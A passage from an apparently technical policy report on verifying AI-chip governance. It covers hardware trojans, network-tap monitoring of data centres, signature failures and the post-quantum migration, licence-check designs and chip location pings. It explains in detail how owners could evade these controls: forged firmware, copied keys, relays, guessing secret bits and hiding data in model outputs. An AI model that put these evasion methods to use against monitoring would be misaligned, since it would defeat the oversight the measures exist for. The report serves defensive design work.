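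In the firmware case, the network equipment maker Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone with a certain password log in as administrator, and another could let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections. Some of the affected releases dated from 2012. Juniper published corrected firmware with the announcement, and its customers had good reason to install it.

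A vendor that found a trojan in its masks could not do the same. It could make new masks and produce clean chips some months later, but every chip made from the old masks would permanently contain the trojan. If each of our example company's 10,000 chips cost $30,000, replacing them would cost $300 million. An owner who benefited from the trojan would also not want to exchange them.

Moving a licence check into silicon therefore prevents a dishonest vendor from removing it later with a firmware update, but also prevents an honest vendor from repairing it that way. Firmware could sometimes work around a faulty circuit, for example by taking random numbers from elsewhere on the chip. Petrie's security blocks rule this out because they treat everything outside themselves as untrusted.

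*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly concludes that safeguards on AI chips in general are likely to have flaws that states could repair only with a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. It recommends considering separate hardware for verification, partly because changing a safeguard on the AI chip itself may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product.

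### Checks before and after manufacture

Inspectors who dismantle a chip need a reference to compare it with, which an open design provides. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes a verifiable supply chain as "within reach" on this basis. It also raises the questions of why a user should trust whoever examined the chip, and whether inspection can show that keys embedded in a chip are trustworthy. Reviewers can also search an open design for suspicious logic before manufacture. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* combines such a search with circuits designed to stop a trigger from reaching any trojan that remains.

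AI chip vendors are unlikely to publish their main designs, but they could publish the design of a small separate part, such as flexHEG's guarantee processor. Publication would also make some attacks easier. *CRESS* notes that a foundry planning a dopant trojan first has to work out from the layout which gates to alter, and a published design would reveal this.

Dismantling a chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If the trojan is in the masks, every chip has it, and one thorough examination could be enough to find it. If a foundry alters only selected wafers, there is a better chance that the sample will miss them. X-rays can image the inside of a chip without destroying it, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail.

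Another non-destructive method is to compare a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean. Becker and colleagues reported in 2014 that such methods could typically detect a trojan only if it made up at least one part in 1,000 to 10,000 of the whole design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, a trojan of several million transistors could therefore go undetected. One of Petrie's security blocks has only 40,000, so an attacker could replace an entire block without measurably changing the chip's power use. Inspectors would also need some other way to establish that the comparison chip is clean.

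A state could instead use a foundry it trusts. But advanced factories have become so expensive that even states outsource their high-performance chips, according to *ICAS*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues. In 2017 a working group of the US defence industry association NDIA recommended a process for approving commercial foundries to make selected military chips. A domestic factory can still employ a spy, as the computer scientist Matthew Hicks says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*. And in a treaty between rivals, each side is likely to suspect the foundry the other trusts most.

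In split manufacture, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a second adds the upper wires. The first foundry does not see how the whole circuit connects, so it has more trouble choosing what to alter. The method depends on keeping the design secret, so it gives little protection to an open design. Even when the design is secret, the first foundry may be able to guess many of the missing connections, and it still makes every transistor.

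Using parts from several suppliers helps protect against tampering if the suppliers do not share a weakness. Petrie's off-switch combines different kinds of security block, but a single foundry would make all of them on the same chip. Three guarantee processors could each come from a different foundry. These processors need much less computing power than an AI chip, so they could also use older manufacturing processes, which more countries have.

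Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed existing countermeasures and found that none gives sufficient protection on its own. They propose combining several, having neutral organisations carry out the checks, and applying the strictest checks to the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm.

### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control faced this problem first. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a genuine warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the weapon works. Researchers therefore built instruments that hide the measurement and show only a yes or no.

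Both sides have to trust such an instrument. The inspector may suspect that a device built by the country that owns the warhead always shows "yes", while the owner may suspect that one built by the inspector's country secretly records the measurement. Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes two attempts to solve this. CIVET ran jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides could check, and TRIS used custom hardware for a single logical operation.

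Researchers at Princeton built an instrument for inspecting nuclear warheads around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. They reasoned that a manufacturer in the 1970s was unlikely to have hidden a trojan in the chip for use in a future warhead inspection.

Cankaya writes that three decades of this work produced mutually trusted electronics only in extremely minimal form, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The instruments may not have been compromised, but neither side could prove that to the other, so a state looking for a reason to reject an unwelcome result could always cite that lack of proof. An AI chip has more than 20 million times as many transistors as a 6502 processor, so two rival states seem unlikely to both trust one.

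### Recording instead of trusting

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build such a chip. In the proposed alternative, each side relies on computers it has made itself, and both sides inspect only the simple optical parts that connect them. The system would produce evidence in five steps:

1. The inspectors place a device called a network tap on the data centre's connection to the outside world. The tap computes hashes of all the data that passes.
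2. The tap sends the inspectors only the hashes. The operator receives a copy of the same signal, recomputes the hashes from its own records and so confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the original data. Later the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and demand the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds this data into three isolated groups of computers inside the data centre. The operator, the inspectors and a third party each supply one group.
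5. Each group checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and looks for breaches of the rules. If all three agree, the result goes to both sides.

The copy in step 2 comes from a passive splitter, in which two glass fibres join so that light from one continues into both. It contains no electronics, so an inspector can check it with a microscope. The tap might still hide information in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, the operator's equipment retransmits the hashes on its own schedule, and a second splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the operator has not changed them.

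Repeating the work of a large AI model takes fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya would give these chips the inputs but withhold the operator's declared answer. A small trusted computer would then compare the chips' answer with the declared one. A compromised chip could not copy the declared answer unless the operator hid it in the inputs. That risk is a good reason to compare results from several parties' machines.

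The answers also have to match exactly. AI chips round their results at every step, so the final figures depend on the order of the additions. An operator would therefore have to record details such as the chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, estimates that if inspectors tolerated small differences, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

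Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, may eventually replace the three groups of computers. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is far too slow to check everything, but might be acceptable for a small random sample.

### Hidden sites, guards and costs

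Inspectors cannot install network taps at a data centre they do not know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover undeclared chips, so a treaty would need another way to account for them, such as tracking chips from the factory.

With a tap on the outside connection, an operator could also still run secret work in a declared data centre, but would find it hard to get the results out. A large model would be difficult to send out undetected, though a short answer might get through. The same paper calculates that an operator who faked hardware failures at a normal rate could send out about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 125 characters of text.

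The whole arrangement depends on guards, who have to make sure that no cable bypasses the tap and nobody carries out a disk. Cankaya would have inspectors continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the equipment they touch, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. The rooms with the three groups of computers would need even stricter protection, because the inspectors' own machines would handle the operator's secret models there. This is a heavy burden, but both states know how to check guards and cables.

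Cankaya's goal is for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet built the complete system. A software simulation of the tap handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Existing network equipment does parts of the job at the higher speed, so this gap looks like an engineering problem.

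Operators would also have to store the recorded data for as long as inspectors might ask for it, and accept short delays while equipment retimes the traffic. An optional check for hidden data fills a machine's memory with random numbers, which would interrupt work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the check also covered the disks. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data with each other. Inspectors would need either much faster taps inside the data centre or a guarded perimeter around the entire training cluster.

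Mismatches will also occur by accident, through a software fault or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. Inspectors can't excuse every mismatch, because an operator could then pass off cheating as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every one as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but does not specify a procedure.

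The system can reveal a violation but not stop one. A state that openly left the agreement could disconnect the taps and keep using its chips.

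## Cryptographic failure and the difficulty of replacing it

Licences, firmware and attestation reports all depend on digital signatures. A signature scheme can fail even if every keyholder is honest and the factory makes every chip as designed. An attacker who finds such a failure does not need a leaked private key or access to a server. The failure is usually a class break, affecting every chip of the same kind, because they all use the same scheme.

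### Broken algorithms, faulty checks and weak random numbers

An algorithm is broken when someone finds a practical way to calculate a private key from its public key, or to produce valid signatures without the private key. Public keys are not secret, so the attacker can do this work far from any chip.

An implementation is faulty when the program or circuit that carries out a sound algorithm contains a mistake. In April 2022 the security researcher Neil Madden published details of such a mistake in Java, a widely used programming platform. It affected signatures in ECDSA, the elliptic-curve algorithm that Petrie chose for the off-switch's main security block. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, neither of which may be zero. Recent versions of Java did not check for zeros, so they accepted a pair of zeros as a valid signature on any message. If a chip's licence check had the same fault,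 its owner could write licences without a key.

Weak random numbers can give away the private key itself. To sign a message with hash *h*, ECDSA picks a secret random number *k*, calculates a number *r* from it, and then calculates

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where *d* is the private key and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime number. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). If the signer uses the same *k* for two messages, anyone who has both signatures can calculate

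*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) and then *d* = (*s*₁ × *k* − *h*₁) / *r*.

Sony made this mistake with its PlayStation 3 games console. In December 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow showed that Sony had reused *k* when signing software, which let the group calculate the private key and sign its own programs.

| Failure | Licences | Firmware | Attestation reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken algorithm | Attacker calculates the regulator's private key | Attacker calculates the vendor's private key | Attacker calculates a chip's private key, or the vendor key that certifies it |
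| Faulty check | Chip accepts an invalid licence | Boot code accepts altered firmware | Regulator's software accepts an invalid report |
| Weak random numbers | Regulator's signatures give away its key, or the chip's nonces repeat and old licences work again | Vendor's signatures give away its key | Chip's signatures give away its key, or the regulator's nonces repeat and old reports pass as new |

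A regulator can correct a fault in its own software without touching a chip, but replacing a broken algorithm is harder because everything that checks signatures has to change. Organisations often put this off. In 2004, researchers published the first collisions in MD5, an older hash function, showing that two different files could have the same hash. Eight years later, Microsoft was still using MD5 in one of its licensing services, and the makers of the Flame spyware exploited this to forge a Microsoft certificate and pass their program off as a Windows update.

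### The discoveries of late 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three offices did not consider the discoveries an "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

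A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate results that do concern post-quantum cryptography. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model found a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) calls the result "completely theoretical" and reads the NSA's advice as a sign that there is no new concern about ML-DSA. NIST (2026) has assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Anthropic says the two sets of findings are unrelated.

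Cryptographers have tried to work out the unnamed algorithms from the NSA's advice. Valsorda points to the agency's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems, which includes elliptic curves (sets of public parameters for algorithms such as ECDSA) other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. He infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that P-384 and the RSA algorithm might serve as temporary replacements. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed on the discovery, gives broader advice, which is to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

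None of this shows that any AI chip's signatures are broken. Nvidia's H100 signs its attestation reports with ECDSA on P-384, a curve the NSA accepts for now. Petrie's off-switch design specifies ECDSA but no particular curve. The findings do make it riskier to build any single algorithm permanently into a chip that must enforce licences for years, because AI models can now find weaknesses that human cryptographers missed.

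### Why the layers can change places

Against a hostile administrator, a check in silicon is stronger than one in firmware, which is stronger than one in ordinary software. This order can reverse when a cryptographic algorithm fails, because the speed of replacing the check then matters most. NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms in software, firmware and hardware while keeping systems secure and running. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the December warnings have made agility the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm.

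| Where the check is | How to change the algorithm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's software | Install a new program and new keys | Other systems that have to change too |
| Updatable firmware | Install a signed update | The update's signature may use the broken algorithm, and the owner may refuse it |
| Fixed boot code | Switch to another algorithm already in the code | Possible only if the designers included one |
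| Fixed circuit with a fixed public key | Replace the chip | Cost, and the owner's refusal |

Software is the quickest to change, but even that can take a long time because organisations depend on software libraries, digital certificates and security hardware from many suppliers. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, reports that NIST found earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migration several years from now, but after their discoveries they moved the date up to the first half of 2027. A cloud provider that only had to change the signature on its own licences could move much faster, because it controls the programs that sign and check them.

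A firmware update cannot fix a broken signature algorithm if the chip's fixed boot code accepts only that algorithm. Suppose the boot code accepts firmware signed with algorithm A, and somebody breaks A. The vendor can write a new release that checks licences with algorithm B, but it must still sign that release with A. An owner who can forge A signatures can sign firmware with no licence check, and the chip cannot distinguish it from the vendor's release. Rollback protection does not help, because the forger can give the altered firmware any version number.

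An honest owner can download the genuine release from the vendor and check its hash against a published one, but a dishonest owner will install the forgery. The regulator could ask every chip to attest its firmware, but the owner can forge those reports too if the chips sign them with A.

Designers can prepare for this by putting both algorithms in the boot code from the start. The boot code must then require both signatures, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker can forge the weaker. Similarly, Valsorda argues that authentication in general is secure only when a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. A chip could also have a fuse that permanently disables A, but the vendor would need the owner to install the update that burns the fuse, preferably before anyone has broken A.

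Silicon has no such remedy, because nobody can rewrite the public key or the ECDSA circuit in Petrie's main block. If ECDSA failed, every block of this design would accept forged licences for the life of the chip. Making the circuit replaceable would solve that problem, but whoever could install a new algorithm could also install one that accepts any licence.

### Signatures made from hashes

The security of a hash-based signature depends only on a hash function that nobody can reverse, and a chip already needs one for secure boot.

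In the simplest version, the signer creates two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a message's hash, one for "0" and one for "1". The public key consists of the hashes of all 512 numbers. To sign, the signer reveals the number from each pair that matches the corresponding bit of the message's hash, and anyone can check these numbers by hashing them. The 256 revealed numbers, at 32 bytes each, make a signature of 8,192 bytes.

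Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and let an attacker combine them into a forgery. Practical schemes therefore create many sets in advance and join their public keys in a tree of hashes, so that the chip has to store only the value at the top. One such scheme, LMS, also uses longer chains of hashes to shorten the signature. The signer has to record which sets it has used, so restoring the signing system from an old backup is dangerous because it may then use a set again. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard, needs no such record but has longer signatures.

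| Scheme | What it relies on | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-384 | Elliptic curves | 96 | 96 |
| LMS, about a million signatures | Hash function | 56 | 1,772 |
| SLH-DSA, 128s version | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | Lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA, largest version | Lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |

The extra length hardly matters for firmware, because a few kilobytes add little to a file of many megabytes and the chip checks the signature only when it starts. A vendor also signs few releases, so it is unlikely to run out of LMS signatures. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft of further SLH-DSA versions for keys that sign only a limited number of messages.

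Licences for an embedded off-switch are more demanding. In one of Petrie's examples, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block every day, or two billion a day. The largest single LMS tree in the standard provides about 33.5 million signatures, which would last 24 minutes. The regulator could stack trees, but would have to keep reliable records for all of them. With SLH-DSA it would need no records, but the licences for a chip with 10,000 blocks would contain about 79 megabytes of signatures per round. ML-DSA would reduce that to 24 megabytes, compared with about 1 megabyte for ECDSA on P-384. A data centre could handle any of these amounts, but fitting a new signature checker into each of thousands of small blocks would be harder.

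### Support in chips and official deadlines

Some open designs for roots of trust already support post-quantum signatures. The first version of Caliptra, which is designed for data-centre chips, could check LMS signatures alongside ECDSA, and the second version added ML-DSA. The boot code of OpenTitan's first chip can check a hash-based signature as well as an ECDSA one. This support matters for flexHEG, the sealed guarantee processor, because its designers recommend building it around OpenTitan or Caliptra, as Ansari notes. A manufacturer would still have to make the post-quantum signature mandatory.

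Older AI chips are worse off. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, two years before NIST published the final standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so its fixed boot code presumably supports neither. Post-quantum software on the host would protect the server's network connections but would not change which firmware the chip accepts.

US deadlines mostly cover government systems:

| Date | Requirement |
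|---|---|
| From 2027 | New commercial equipment for national security systems must be able to use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| By 2030 | Agencies phase out older national security systems that cannot use them |
| 31 December 2030 | Other high-value and high-impact federal systems use post-quantum methods to establish encryption keys |
| 31 December 2031 | The same federal systems use post-quantum signatures |
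| 2035 | Target for completing the federal migration |

The NSA announced the requirements for national security systems in October 2026. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines for other federal systems. It also calls for a rule requiring certain government contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

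The order gives encryption an earlier deadline than signatures partly because spies can record encrypted data now and read it once they can break the algorithm, whereas they can't use a forged signature until then. This is less reassuring for chips, because a chip sold in 2027 may still trust its original key in the 2030s. The NSA calls this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later".

None of these deadlines directly covers privately owned AI chips, but they may influence vendors that sell the same products to governments and companies. The executive order also requires federal agencies to publish guidance by March 2027 on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. A regulator with such a list for each chip model could find out within hours which chips a newly broken algorithm affected, whereas at present it would have to ask every vendor.

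### Off-switch blocks without public keys

Since nobody can change a block's algorithm after manufacture, Petrie proposes building different kinds of block into each chip. Some could use post-quantum signatures. Three other designs each remove a possible point of failure: the random numbers, the public-key algorithm, or cryptography altogether.

The block without random numbers makes its nonces by joining its identity number to a counter. Each time it uses a licence, it permanently changes one antifuse, so the counter can never go back. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. The design's weak point is that the high voltage needed to change the antifuses comes from outside the block. If an owner could cut off that supply without the block noticing, the counter would stay where it was and the same licence would work repeatedly. The design still relies on a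 public-key signature.

The second design replaces that signature with a secret key shared by the block and the regulator. The block sends a random nonce, and the regulator encrypts it with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. The block does the same calculation and compares the results. Quantum computers would affect ciphers of this kind much less than ECDSA or RSA, according to *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026).

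Petrie gives the area of a suitable AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40-nanometre process. That is probably a misprint, because that area fits only a few dozen logic gates and AES needs thousands. The blocks could still fit, because 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100 if each were as large as the main ECDSA block.

### Guessing the secret bits

The third design uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random secret bits in each block and gives the regulator a copy. To request a licence, the block sends the regulator 50 randomly chosen positions, and the regulator replies with the bits at those positions. Petrie assumes monthly licences and allows for some restarts, for a total of about 100 licences over five years.

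The owner passes every licence to the chip and can record it. In the worst case, no position comes up twice, so 100 licences reveal 100 × 50 = 5,000 bits, half of the secret. A new challenge then covers about 25 bits that the owner knows and 25 that the owner has to guess, which leaves 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible answers. If the block allows one attempt per second, finding the right answer takes about 194 days on average and at most about 388.

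For that effort, the owner gains one more month of use from one block. The owner can guess at all the blocks on a chip at the same time, so extra blocks do not multiply the time. But a chip that computes for one month after more than a year of guessing is of little use.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that randomly chosen positions never repeat. With repeats, 100 licences would reveal only about 3,900 bits on average. A typical challenge would then contain about 30 unknown bits, and trying every answer would take more than 30 years.

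Other assumptions favour the regulator:

- **Few restarts.** A block loses its allowance when the power goes off. A chip that restarted once a week would need about 260 licences in five years. Even with repeated positions, a typical challenge would then have only about 14 unknown bits, which the owner could guess in under five hours.
- **A reliable delay.** If the owner could make the block's timer run 1,000 times too fast, the 388 days would shrink to about nine hours.
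- **A fixed challenge.** The number of unknown bits varies by chance. With half of the secret revealed, about one challenge in 300 has 15 or fewer. If the block issued a new challenge every second on request, the owner would find one of these in about five minutes and could try every answer in about nine hours.
- **Unreadable antifuses.** An owner who can read the bits with a microscope or probe does not have to guess.

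A block would need to keep the same challenge until it receives the right answer, even through a restart, but Petrie does not specify whether it does. If the block issued a new challenge after each wrong answer, easy ones would keep coming up by chance and the owner would succeed after about 20 days on average. A designer could instead store more secret bits or ask for more of them each time. With 20,000 bits stored and 100 requested per licence, 50 bits would be unknown in the worst case, and trying every answer at one per second would take about 36 million years.

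### The cost of shared secrets

More secret bits mean more storage on the chip and at the regulator. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, the totals would be:

| Block design | Stored in each block | Secrets the regulator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Public key and random nonces | Public key | One private key |
| Public key and counter | Public key and about 2,000 antifuses | One private key |
| AES-256 | 256 secret bits | 32 gigabytes |
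| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits | 1.25 terabytes |

An ordinary disk can hold 1.25 terabytes, so the regulator's main expense would be protecting the secrets. It needs them every time it issues a licence, so it cannot leave them in a vault. The factory also handles them when it programs the chips. A thief who copied them all could license every block that used them, and the regulator could not replace the secrets in those blocks, because antifuses are permanent.

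Shared secrets are also a poor fit for international agreements. A state can check a public-key signature without being able to make one, but anyone who holds a block's shared secret can write licences for it. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography* describes a November 2025 memorandum that directs the US defence department to replace shared keys in its own systems with post-quantum public-key algorithms by the end of 2030, with some exceptions.

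These drawbacks matter less if only some of a chip's blocks use shared secrets and a separate organisation holds those secrets. A thief who stole them would still have to defeat the public-key blocks, and someone who broke ECDSA would still have to defeat the blocks that do not use it.

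## A worked comparison: checking where a chip is

Engineers can build a location check in software, firmware or silicon, so it is convenient for comparing the layers. Interest in location checks comes mainly from concern about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

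### Timing a reply

Suppose an exporter has permission to sell chips to a data centre in Singapore, and the regulator wants to confirm that the chips have not gone on to China. In a ping-based check, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. When the signed reply arrives, the server stops the timer, checks the signature and works out how far away the chip could be.

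Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200 × *t* km there and back, so the chip is at most

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* km

away. A reply after 10 ms puts it within 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

Hainan, China's southernmost province, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 19 ms cannot be in China. An ordinary connection inside Singapore can easily meet that limit. Hanoi is little more than 100 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a nearby server within about 1 ms to rule out China, which can make the check nearly useless in northern Vietnam.

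Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that speed and require an answer from Singapore within about 12 ms.

Other systems try to be more precise by learning how long ordinary internet traffic takes over each route. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that an owner could make a chip look closer than it is by using dark fibre, spare cable that carries no other traffic, to send replies back sooner than these systems expect. A limit set by the speed of light does not have this problem, but it is less precise. IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method.

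The chip also needs time to sign. If signing normally takes 5 ms, the server might subtract 5 ms before calculating the distance. An owner who found a way to sign in 1 ms would then gain 4 ms, or 400 km. The safe choice is to subtract nothing, but then no chip that takes 5 ms to sign could pass the 1 ms test in Hanoi. A dedicated signing circuit would help because it could be fast and predictable.

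### Three versions of the check

The simplest version is an agent, a program on the host that reports the machine's internet address or a site name that an administrator typed in. The agent could read a GPS receiver instead, but satellite signals are unreliable inside data centres, and IAPS notes that faking them can cost as little as $200.

The second version is the signed reply described above, in which firmware handles the exchange and the key is stored in the chip. In the third version, the reply depends on physical features of the individual chip, such as small manufacturing differences, instead of a stored key.

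| Attack | Agent reports an address | Signed reply with a key in the chip | Reply bound to physical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Works, because the administrator can edit the address | Fails, because the server calculates the distance itself | Works only if the owner can imitate the chip's measurements |
| Extra delay | Has no effect on the address | Makes the chip look farther away | Makes the chip look farther away |
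| Relay at the approved site | Works, because the server sees the relay's address | Fails, because the detour takes time | Fails, unless a slow measurement hides the detour |
| Copied key at the approved site | Unnecessary | Works for that chip | Does not apply, because there is no stored key |

The agent is the weakest because the owner controls everything it reports.

### Delays and relays

Adding delay cannot make a distant chip look near, as long as the server treats the response time only as an upper limit on the chip's distance. A system that uses the response time to estimate the distance is easier to fool. Suppose the only server is in Tokyo, about 1,800 km from Shanghai and 5,300 km from Singapore. A chip in Shanghai can answer in about 18 ms. If its owner delays each reply by 35 ms, the chip appears to be as far from Tokyo as Singapore is.

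A server in Singapore would expose the trick, because Shanghai is about 3,800 km away and a reply by fibre would take at least 38 ms. Regulators therefore need servers near the approved sites. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that this would take 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 a year each.

That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with IAPS's other estimate of under $1 million for several years. Regulators might be able to rent capacity from existing cloud providers instead, as the developers of one demonstration did. Spread over a million chips, even the higher estimate is only $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year.

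A relay at the approved site fails for the same reason as the delay trick. It can receive the nonce in Singapore, pass it to Shanghai and return a genuine signature, but the detour still takes at least 38 ms. The owner cannot save time by having the chip sign in advance, because nobody knows the nonce before the server sends it. If the nonces were predictable, a machine in Singapore could store signatures the chip had made in advance and return each one immediately.

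Owners can also delay a chip's replies to create doubt about its location. A chip that always answers 50 ms late could be almost anywhere within 5,000 km, but a congested network can cause the same delay. The regulator needs a rule for chips that repeatedly fail to prove where they are, or owners will have little reason to fix a bad connection.

### A copied key at the approved site

The timing cannot show where a chip is if the chip's key is in Singapore. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors, although the TEE.fail attack did not extract any from an AI chip. If an owner extracted one from an AI chip in China, an ordinary computer at the approved site could use it to reply in the chip's place.

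One such computer could stand in for a whole data centre. If the server queried each of 10,000 chips once an hour, the computer would need to produce only about three signatures a second. The owner would still need all 10,000 keys, so the attack becomes a class break only if extraction is cheap, for instance through a firmware flaw that exposes the key. Even an extraction cost of $1,000 a chip would add only about 3% to the smuggler's expenses if each chip cost $30,000.

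The key is also safer in the AI chip than in a separate component. On some of Nvidia's Ampere boards, firmware attestation depended on a separate security chip, which an owner could presumably move to a machine in Singapore without reading the key.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose removing the key from the location check. They identify each AI chip by its hardware fingerprint, a pattern of measurable physical differences. Their proof of concept recognised previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy in "small-scale tests".

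The abstract does not give the number of chips tested, which largely determines how strong the evidence is. Even if the researchers tested 30 chips once each without error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, a regulator checking 10,000 legitimate chips could face up to 1,000 false alarms per round. A larger test would also need to cover chips that have aged, run hot or changed their clock speed, since any of these might alter the fingerprint.

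Even a perfect fingerprint would not be enough if the owner could imitate it. The owner has the chip and can measure it as often as necessary. If the chip always gives the same measurements, a computer at the approved site can replay a recording of them. The regulator would need to vary the test each time, and the chip's responses would have to be too complicated for the owner to predict.

Variation in the time it takes to measure a fingerprint also makes a chip's location harder to check. Suppose the measurement takes two seconds, give or take 1%. That 20 ms variation corresponds to 2,000 km, so a relay between Singapore and Hainan could go undetected. A physical fingerprint therefore has to be quick to measure, or the chip has to use it to produce a key that can sign quickly, but then an attacker again has a key to probe for.

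### The CSET study

The most systematic comparison of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a location from nearby networks.

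They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, which is unsurprising because an owner can edit a report or stage a video.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations" and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

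Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes two of those limits, reporting CSET's findings second-hand. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles through fibre and back, which leaves very little room for ordinary network delays. A ping also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not reveal a Chinese company renting one in Singapore.

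The cost ranking could reverse against an owner who has copied the keys, because every ping would receive a correct answer even if an inspector would find the racks empty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests using pings first, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong. This works well for chips that go silent or answer late. Copied keys give no such warning, so a regulator would also have to visit some sites that had passed every check.

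Avellar identifies another gap, between the factory and the data centre. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot answer a ping, and smugglers often divert chips at that stage. The regulator would learn of the problem only when the chip failed to appear at its destination.

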